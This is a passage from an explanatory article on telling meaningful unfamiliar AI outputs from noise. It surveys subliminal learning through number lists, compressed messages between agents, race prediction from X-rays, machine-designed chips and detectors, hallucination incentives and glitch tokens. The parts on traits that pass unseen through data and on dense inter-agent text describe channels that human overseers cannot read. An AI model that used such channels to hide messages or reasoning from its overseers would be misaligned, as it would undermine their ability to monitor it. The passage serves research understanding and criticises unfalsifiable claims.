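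The shared start is essential. In a model that started training from different random weights, the first weight might reduce the liking for wolves, and the same training on numbers would then lower that liking to −0.1.

This argument has two limits as an explanation of the real experiments. It covers only small steps, and long training may lead to matching numbers in some other way. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the wolf experiment the teacher had only received an instruction, so the argument applies only if the instruction altered the teacher's outputs roughly as a small change in the weights would.

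### A fragile effect

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They mostly used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W<sub>0</sub> is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r) BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width (called the rank), and α controls the strength of the addition. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

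Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low or very high ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all of the student's weights. A student with more trainable weights may learn only which digits are common, and not the preference that made them common.

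The effect also depended on an apparently irrelevant sentence at the start of the conversation, which told the model its name. The researchers trained the same Qwen model with different versions of this sentence and then tested it with the same or another version. The table gives the highest share of answers that mentioned wolves at any rank they tried in this comparison:

| Name in training | Name in the test | Answers with wolves |
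|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | No sentence | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |

A student model that talked about wolves almost all the time under one name hardly ever did so under another. Nief and colleagues traced this to the name itself. Most of the effect disappeared when they switched off the LoRA addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of it came back when they switched the addition on only for that word.

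They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That may be true of the open models they studied, but Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains those results too. The effect also varies among open models, since Nief and colleagues found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

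Subliminal learning is the clearest case in this group of a signal that is noise to people but not to a model, though it is less clear that the numbers *mean* anything. Any capable model can use BabelTele text to answer questions about a document, but in subliminal learning the student had to train on thousands of lists of numbers before its behaviour changed. Even then, it showed the preference only in the right context. The numbers seem to carry a trace of the teacher more than a message. People can also easily understand the trait that the numbers transfer, a liking for wolves.

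### When a model writes for itself

Unreadable text can also appear in the reasoning that models write before they answer. It might improve their answers because it contains useful content that people can't follow, or simply because it adds tokens. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. Duan and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved some algorithmic tasks more accurately when the researchers added meaningless filler tokens. So if deleting the unreadable parts of a model's reasoning makes its answers worse, that doesn't prove those parts had any meaning.

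Messages between models are better evidence of content, because the second model receives only what the first one wrote. Zhu and colleagues compressed the messages between two agents working together on research tasks into BabelTele. When both agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the messages used 39% fewer tokens and the pair kept 96.6% of its original score. When one agent was GPT-5.4, they used 44% fewer tokens and the pair kept 99.7%. Filler tokens could not have passed on the first agent's findings. This shows that models can use very dense text, but not that they are doing so whenever their reasoning becomes hard to read.

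The text that models write for people now often has some of the same density. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, in casual chats, programming sessions and school essays. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading, such as stacks of three or more nouns, rare combinations of words, nouns used as verbs, long gaps between words that belong together, and verbs for living things applied to objects or ideas. One model wrote "Sometimes chaos has a 1099", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that a 1099 is an American tax form for irregular income.

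All nine leading models used more rare word combinations than people do, and more often described lifeless things as if they were alive. Most also used longer gaps and more stacked nouns. To check whether the subject matter was responsible, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changed the wording but kept roughly the same content. Most of the difficult features became less common, so the models could usually have used plainer wording. However, translation programs tend to produce common phrases whatever they translate. The researchers also did not test how well people understood any of the texts.

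They suspect that the later stages of training are the cause. Human ratings reward clear answers, but when a model trains on mathematics or programming, a program can check whether the final answer is right, and no reader has to understand the text. If training also penalises long answers, it will favour shorter ways of saying the same thing. Results from three versions of Olmo, an open model, fit this explanation. The versions differ in how much of the later training they have had. The difficult features were more common in the version that follows instructions than in the basic version, and more common still in the version trained to reason.

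Clark and colleagues tested the idea directly on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it to turn lists of facts about an event into English sentences, and rewarded it for being correct. In some runs they also penalized length. Each sentence had two equally correct forms, and in most cases one was shorter, like "she knew that he had left" and "she knew he had left". People tend to keep the "that" when what follows is less predictable.

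Without a length penalty, the model developed no consistent preference for either form. With any length penalty, it came to choose the shorter form almost every time, unless the researchers also penalised it for drifting from its original way of writing, in which case the change was more gradual. The habit spread to similar phrases that had not appeared in training, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four unrelated constructions, it affected only one, the choice between forms like "the owner's dog" and "the dog of the owner", and only when there was no penalty for drifting.

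Pressure to keep text short can therefore make a model's writing less like human writing without adding new meaning. This trend is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

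## Which strange results have been confirmed by outside checks?

Most of the experiments on unreadable text used another language model to judge the results. Hospital records, physical measurements and proof checkers provide more independent checks. They can show that a result is correct even though it makes no sense to people, but a correct result may still have an ordinary explanation.

### Race in X-rays

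In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks that can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists widely believe is almost impossible. The networks learned from three large collections of chest X-rays labelled with the race each patient had reported. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category, so the networks were predicting how patients identify themselves, not their genetic ancestry.

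The researchers measured success by the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient in a group than to a randomly chosen patient outside it. Suppose two Black patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4 for "Black", and two patients who are not Black get 0.6 and 0.2. The network ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

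On new patients from the same collection, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. On collections from other hospitals, it was still between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks trained on other kinds of scan reached 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

A network might do this by recognising something else that differs between the groups, such as build or disease. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tried to predict race from that information alone:

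| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | up to 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | up to 0.65 |

The networks also reached about 0.94 on X-rays that showed no disease, and 0.94 to 0.96 when the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Balancing the diseases may also have left fewer training images, so it is hard to tell how much disease contributed.

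The strangest results came from damaged images. Networks trained on X-rays put through a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fine detail, still recognised race when the radiologists could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Even with images of 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image.

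Tests by Gichoya and colleagues on several hospitals' records leave little doubt that networks can predict recorded race, but the team could not find any image region or feature that explained the predictions. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays, and Gichoya and colleagues suspect that its training method caused the low score.

### Anatomy or equipment?

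The way hospitals take X-rays may be part of the answer. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted this, because their networks worked across hospitals and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. In 2024 William Lotter published evidence that the technical settings do matter. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe view position as one of the major contributors he found. The beam can pass through the chest from back to front or from front to back, and hospitals often use the second view for patients who are too ill to stand. If one group gets that view more often, the view gives a network a clue about race. A network that works at a second hospital could still be using this clue, because both hospitals may choose views in the same way.

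Sutariya and Petersen also cite Burns and colleagues, who identified race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in average pixel values, but these counts contain more information than an average, because a picture that is half black and half white has different counts from an evenly grey one with the same average. A clue like this could be present in every part of an X-ray, which would help explain why one ninth of it was usually enough.

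Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, changed how race was paired with sex and age in their test images. Their network's AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 when every White patient in the test was a woman and every other patient was a man. Pairing race with age in a similar way lowered it to 0.85. They conclude that networks may recognise race primarily through such confounders, which are other characteristics that correlate with race. But the network kept most of its ability after each change, so sex and age seem to explain only a small part of it.

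Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe in words the clues a network uses to identify a patient's race from an X-ray. They trained a network on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients, and it classified about 75% of new ones correctly. They selected White and Asian patients' X-rays that the network had classified with high confidence, and used a second AI system to describe the differences between the two sets. Most of the descriptions were about medical procedures, such as where the tip of an implanted tube lay, and few were about anatomy. The system also described the Asian patients' X-rays as normal more often than the White patients'.

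Shen and colleagues infer that non-biological confounders largely explain how networks recognise race. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the network may not have used the differences they found between the two sets. The system can propose only differences that people have words for, and in a test on 57 pairs of sets with known differences, its first answer scored 47%. A tube near the heart can't explain why networks can recognise race from almost any ninth of the image. The equipment and the way staff use it probably account for part of the signal, but nobody has explained all of it.

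Networks that diagnose disease from X-rays might not use information about race even if it is available. Sutariya and Petersen trained such networks and used a probe to read race from their activations. The AUC was only 0.64 on new patients from the same collection and 0.62 on patients from another hospital. When they cropped the X-rays to a box around the lungs, the AUC for the other hospital fell to 0.59, while diagnosis stayed almost as accurate. They had taken several precautions against bias from the start, so networks trained less carefully might encode more information about race. They also describe work by Glocker and colleagues, in which diagnostic networks contained about as much information about race as a network trained only on everyday photographs.

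### Right for the wrong reason

A prediction can be correct and still depend on the medical equipment used rather than on signs of the condition itself. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions a case in which the identity of the scanner was enough to predict hip fractures perfectly. It also mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, which doctors can treat with a drain.

Suppose a hospital has two scanners, and 90% of the patients scanned on the first have a fracture, compared with 10% on the second. A network that detects only which scanner was used will get 90% of new patients right at that hospital. At another hospital, where every patient is scanned on the first kind of scanner and half have fractures, the network will answer "fracture" every time and be right 50% of the time.

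It is also hard to tell from accuracy alone which surprising predictions have a medical basis. Networks can predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients feel, and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes this as a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. But *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that a network trained by Hill and colleagues predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. Avoiding beans presumably doesn't visibly change the knee, but the images may contain clues about who the patients are or where they had their X-rays.

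### A marker in the blood

Researchers can sometimes find out what a network relies on and then test it separately. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) examines Pleiades, a network with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and used to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, so Goodfire expected the network to rely on that. Using a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire instead found nine features that accounted for most of the network's success, all of which closely tracked fragment length.

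Goodfire tested this clue without the network by building a simple statistical formula that used only fragment lengths. It started with 2,478 candidate measures, seven for each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 that most consistently helped to separate patients from healthy people in a group of 81. The formula had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from another study. Similar formulas based on methylation and on the types of cell the fragments came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. Combining all three kinds of information gave 0.84. Goodfire's final formula scored 0.51 on data from patients with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain diseases in general.

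The test included only 25 people, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. They overlap, so the test doesn't firmly establish that fragment length is the better marker. Goodfire also acknowledges that the lengths may reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease, a doubt that also applies to the findings on race in X-rays.

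If further studies confirm the marker, people will have no trouble understanding it. Length is a familiar concept, and cancer researchers already study the lengths of DNA fragments in blood. The network was useful because it pointed to a measurement that Alzheimer's researchers had not explored systematically.

### Chips that look random

A designed object offers a more direct check, because engineers can build it and measure what it does. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton published a paper in *Nature Communications* on a method for designing wireless chips. Engineers usually adjust circuits they already know, while Sengupta's group starts from the required performance and works backwards to a layout (Princeton University, 2025). Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that this takes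 hours, while people would need weeks.

The resulting metal structures have irregular outlines and no obvious plan. Sengupta calls them "random shaped" in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* and says they allow previously unachievable performance. The group has also demonstrated its methods in hardware. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites the group's 2025 conference paper on amplifiers that work between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

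Engineers can simulate how a signal passes through any given layout, but they can't easily divide the layout into parts with separate jobs, as they could with a circuit a person had designed. That difficulty is probably what Sengupta means when he says people can't understand the layouts.

We should expect a wide search to produce irregular shapes. A grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or empty, has 2<sup>256</sup> possible layouts, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. The left half mirrors the right in only 2<sup>128</sup> of them, fewer than one in 10<sup>38</sup>. Engineers may prefer symmetrical layouts because they are easier to think about, but a program without that preference will almost never produce one unless symmetrical layouts also work much better than the rest.

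### Detectors found by search

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. The LIGO observatory first detected these waves in 2015 by comparing laser light from two arms, each four kilometres long. Krenn and colleagues described a general grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with up to 463 adjustable numbers. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so a program can turn one layout into a very different one by changing the numbers. Their program ran many searches in parallel, kept the best results and removed parts that made no difference, using about 1.5 million hours of processor time in total.

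At least 50 of the designs beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors, in simulation. The researchers had first optimised Voyager's settings for each task, so the comparison was fair in that respect. For signals from the aftermath of colliding neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector that can pick up signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 4.1³ ≈ 69 times as much space, so it should detect roughly that many times more of these events.

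Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO's design, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first designs looked like "alien things". Even after simplifying them, the researchers needed months to understand one that sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. The ring probably reduces quantum noise through a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. Adhikari estimates that the idea would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive. Krenn and colleagues have simplified and explained three of the designs in detail.

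These results come from simulations, and the search exposed weaknesses in those simulations. When the simulation measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program produced designs that were excellent at exactly those frequencies, so the researchers increased the number to 100. They also found that heat in the mirror coatings would make some of their simplified designs unacceptably noisy. They had to optimise the designs again with a minimum distance between parts of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres.

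A quantum experiment designed with Krenn's software has worked when built. Two particles are entangled when they share a single quantum state, even if they are far apart. Physicists have known since the 1990s how to entangle particles that have never interacted. According to Quanta Magazine, Krenn's student Soren Arlt used a program called PyTheus to look for the best way to do this. The resulting design was so different from the standard one that Krenn was convinced it was wrong, but a mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked. The design was simpler than the standard one because it used multiphoton interference, an effect from another area of optics.

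The way a program presents its designs also affects how strange they seem. Scientific American reports that Krenn and colleagues needed days or weeks to understand the designs of an early program, MELVIN, but could read those of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately.

The detectors are evidence that a search can find good designs people had missed, but not that a machine has unfamiliar concepts. The program that found them uses a standard numerical method that adjusts numbers until a score improves. It is not a neural network and has no learned representation of a ring or of noise. The chip designers did use neural networks, but we can't tell from a working chip what those networks represent.

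Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025) compares the detector designs with AlphaGo's move 37. The game itself was the check on that move. Some commentators first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won, and Go players later understood the move's purpose. The win alone was weak evidence that the move was good, since AlphaGo won three other games of the match without it.

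### Accepting a proof before anyone follows it

Mathematics allows a stricter check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The theorem implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

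A check like this lets mathematicians accept a theorem before anyone has followed the argument. They still have to read the statement, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, which can't be negative, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula may mean something different from what a reader expects. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof.

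Once a proof passes Lean's check, mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but not why, or whether the same idea would work elsewhere. Passing also doesn't imply that the proof contains a concept that people cannot understand. Each step is simple enough for a person to check, but there may be far too many steps. At one step a minute, checking a million steps would take almost two years without a break.

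### Counting the failures

A proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is correct even if the AI wrote a million failed proofs first. For most other kinds of result, the number of failures matters, because a wrong idea can pass a test by luck. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 unusual biomarkers, of which 20 are real. A test that passes all the real ones and 5% of the others will confirm 69 markers, 20 real and 49 false. If researchers publish only those, most of the published markers will be false. A second, independent test with the same error rate would leave about 22, including all 20 real ones.

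Strange successes also attract more attention than strange failures. Magazines will write about a baffling chip that works, but they have little reason to write about one that doesn't.

Some researchers report how often unusual designs fail. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) describes about 10,000 simulations of antennas made up of small squares. At first about 40% of the layouts resonated, as this kind of antenna must do to work. A program that filtered out unpromising layouts before simulation raised this to 52%, so nearly half still failed. These figures also show that resonance is common among irregular layouts. It is harder to find a layout that meets a chosen specification, in this case reflecting no more than a tenth of the signal's power. The paper presents four such designs, which had been checked by simulation but not yet built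 and measured.

Krenn and colleagues published their detector designs in a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. It contains only designs that beat the baseline, so it doesn't show how many equally strange designs failed to beat it.

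## When is a strange output simply a mistake?

Some strange results have held up when checked against a standard other than the model's own score, but many strange outputs are false. Researchers can explain several common kinds of error without any unfamiliar concept, so it is hard to argue that these errors are valid in a way people can't see, as defenders sometimes suggest.

### Invented facts

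In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

The model did nothing odd by the standard of its training score. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the model gets the best expected score by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, yet 364 out of every 365 dates it writes will be wrong.

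Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors, in a mixture with half of each. A model can do the easier task too, by accepting only the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. They show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in telling apart) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text. In the birthday example, the model gives no date enough probability to accept it, so it rejects the true date and is wrong on half of the mixture. V/E is 1/364 and δ is 0. By the formula, at least 99.7% of the dates must be wrong, almost exactly the 364 in 365 we started with.

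To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of new species.

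A model's answers about people's birthdays are unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar concept, because almost nothing about a person determines the date. The model can memorise a birthday or guess it, but it has no pattern to learn.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Suppose a model has an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and the model should abstain.

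In general, a guess with a probability p of being right is worth p − k(1 − p) when a mistake costs k points. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state this threshold in the instructions, so that a model can decide whether to answer:

| Cost of a mistake | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Value of a guess at 30% | Value of a guess at 80% |
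|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests and finds that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. It does not compare how much models invent when trained under different scoring rules, so it shows an incentive to invent answers but not the size of its effect. The paper also rejects the view that invented facts are inevitable, because a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers would never invent anything if it said "I don't know" to everything else.

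Guessing the birthday was a good decision under the scoring rule, but the invented date is still false, so someone who defends it as valid by the model's own standard is partly right.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination also depends on the standard used to judge it, as with the outdated answer about the Olympics. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework, introduced by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true.

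### Miscounted letters

For a while, even the largest language models gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two. The usual explanation is that they receive tokens, not letters. GPT-4, for example, receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry". Capitals, spaces and punctuation change the split. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) counts 22 different tokens in a short list of ways to write the word. The model has to learn the spelling of each token from indirect evidence.

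Splitting a word into tokens preserves the information needed to count its letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the letter counts of the tokens add up to the count for the whole word. In "strawberry", "str" has one r, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, which makes three. A model could store such counts for every token in its vocabulary and add them up.

Rabe and colleagues tested whether models miscount letters because they lack the spelling of each token. They trained two small models on the same text in the same order, but also gave one of them the spellings. That model counted letters correctly in 27.4% of cases, compared with 12.6% for the other. So missing spelling is part of the problem, but most answers were wrong even when the model had it. Neither model could spell a word backwards.

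A model that answers "two" may be counting a double letter once, which would give one r in "carrot" and two in "mirror", but this rule doesn't explain some other miscounts. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Counting double letters once can never give more than the true number, so these varying answers look more like guesses.

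Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues reported that many models had learned to answer this question but that recent models still got small variants of it wrong, so a model may have learned the answer without learning to count letters.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

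In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat when asked to. Researchers now call these glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes them to tokens appearing too rarely in the training text. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and these numbers become useful only as training adjusts them on many different sentences. If a token hardly ever appears, its numbers carry little or no information about how people use it.

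Glitch tokens are the opposite of unreadable text that a model can use. People can often read them easily, though they are close to noise for the model. The model still has to produce some output, but the token has no learned meaning that someone could cite to defend that output.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", which one model receives as a single token. When asked about it, the model describes a game about building forts. When a space splits the word into "fort awesome", the model gives the relevant answer, a library of icons.

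The researchers then kept the text the same and changed only how it was split into tokens. For each glitch token, a program looked for other tokens that spell the same string, and kept a replacement only if it worked on several test prompts. On a separate set of prompts, this repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens across ten models. The models could therefore handle most of these strings, and had failed because of the single token that normally represented each one. What a model learns well also seems to be tied to particular tokens. When the researchers stopped a model from forming the glitch token "rastructure", it received "Infrastructure" as three tokens instead of one, and began to fail on a word it had previously handled well.

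Language models still have glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and their own tests found that 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 17.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's were glitch tokens. The tests counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or say how many characters it has. Many of these tokens may be ordinary words that the model uses correctly but can't spell, so the share of barely trained tokens must be smaller.

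### Between one valid state and another

Researchers can also cause garbled output themselves by pushing a network into a state it never reaches on its own. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next picture of a simulated car in a valley from the current picture, the car's momentum and a push to the left or right. The network's activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill.

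Another test used the more common method, which moves the activations in a straight line from one position to another. The predicted picture often became garbled along the way. Sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position that part represents.

The circle of weekdays shows why a straight line can fail. Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). The point halfway between them is (0.05, 0.22), well inside the circle. Its nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.8 away, almost the distance between adjacent days. Training never required the network to handle that point sensibly.

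The garbled pictures meet no available standard. They match neither the simulation nor the researchers' request, and training never scored them, because no picture of the car produces those activations. It would be a mistake to read them as images of something between two positions that only the network can represent. The jumps produce valid pictures of the car in the wrong place, so they are also errors, even though the shape of the curve predicts where the car will land.

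The opposite error was also possible in Goodfire's example. Someone who had tried only straight lines might have concluded that the network has no usable representation of position, when the method did not suit the representation.

### Mistakes that come and go

If a model makes a mistake because it applies an unfamiliar rule, we would expect the mistake to recur in similar cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four that share the same logic but differ in wording, objects or layout. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly four times each.

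The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. Given four tries, they could solve every family at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

Some of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a family requires 16 correct answers in a row. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives the figures for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors were spread evenly and independently, it would pass

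0.978<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.70

or 70% of the families. It actually passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in some of them. Both figures would fit, for instance, if the model never failed on 92.4% of the families and gave a wrong answer 29% of the time, at random, on the rest. Other divisions are possible, but any that fits has to make some families harder than others.

The errors are structured in the sense that the question helps to predict them. But this is weak evidence for an unfamiliar concept, since a pupil who has trouble with fractions also makes most mistakes on questions about fractions. According to Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of all wrong answers misjudged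 a position, direction or path, and another 23% miscounted objects. The simplest explanation is that models don't see pictures clearly enough.

The exam doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had answered it wrongly at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' scores, even though at least three of the four raters had to answer each original question correctly for it to be included.

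Repeated runs can help separate consistent errors from those that depend on chance. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) describes models that diagnosed the causes of faults, with three runs for each case. Moving from a weaker model to a stronger one mostly removed errors that had depended on chance. The share of cases solved on some runs and missed on others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

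Errors that persist are more likely to reveal a rule that people don't know than errors that come and go, though they may also result from missing information or poor perception of the input. When errors come and go, we learn very little from a single wrong answer. To find evidence of a rule, we would have to show that particular wrong answers occur more often than chance would explain, and that the same ones still do when the question changes slightly.

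### What would count against the claim?

For any list of outputs, including these errors, someone can invent a standard by which all of them are correct. They could say that the model uses its own calendar for birthdays or its own definition of a letter, or simply that the right answer is whatever the model gave. The claim that strange outputs are valid in the model's own domain therefore fits any outputs, so it can't be refuted and gives us no information.

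Suppose a model is asked to count the r's in each of 20 words, and always answers 1, 2 or 3. There are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, possible lists of answers. Someone defending the answers can justify any of these lists by making up a rule afterwards, just as someone who chooses the key afterwards can find any message in 1101. If they instead announce beforehand that the model counts double letters once, only one list fits, so the claim can be tested. The answers to the question about "DEEPSEEK" show how such a claim can fail.

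To make a claim about the world, someone defending a strange output has to state the standard of correctness before seeing the outputs and keep to it. They can't defend an answer as true and then, when it turns out to be false, defend it as good for the training score. They also have to describe the distinction the model supposedly draws well enough to predict what the model will do with new inputs. The distinction doesn't need a name, and the description can be a second program that sorts the inputs, as long as it is fixed in advance.

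The predictions must also differ from those of more ordinary explanations, such as guessing, a badly trained "glitch" token, or a clue that people overlooked, like the equipment that may help networks to recognise race in X-rays. If an unfamiliar concept and a glitch token would both produce the same odd answer, we can't use that answer to tell them apart. Splitting the same string into different tokens might help, because an error caused by a glitch token should then disappear.

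No number of failed tests can refute the claim that some strange outputs reflect concepts that people lack, because the next output might be the exception. Someone defending the claim can make it testable by specifying the model, the kind of output and the share of cases that should pass.

Finally, a defender can't count our failure to understand an output as evidence in its favour. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a certain output reflects an unfamiliar concept and a 90% chance that it is noise. Researchers search for a meaning and find none. Let this happen 95% of the time with an unfamiliar concept, because such concepts are hard to find, and 99% of the time with noise. The chance that the output reflects an unfamiliar concept is now

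(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

The failed search has lowered it slightly, from 10% to 9.6%.

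## How can researchers tell an unfamiliar structure from noise?

Pierucci and colleagues propose a protocol for finding concepts that researchers can test but not yet describe. The protocol separates identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, recognise when it is active and change it with consistent results. Interpreting it means saying what it stands for in human terms. Astronomers similarly list a radio source by its position in the sky before they know what kind of object it is.

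The protocol sets three conditions. Researchers must be able to find the same structure again across a defined set of inputs, changing the structure must alter what the model does, and attempts to describe it must give weak or inconsistent answers while the structure stays the same. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of what such a search might find. In one, activating a representation makes distant words in a text more likely to share a spelling feature. In another, a single representation is active for music, number sequences and certain sentence structures.

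### Deciding what would count

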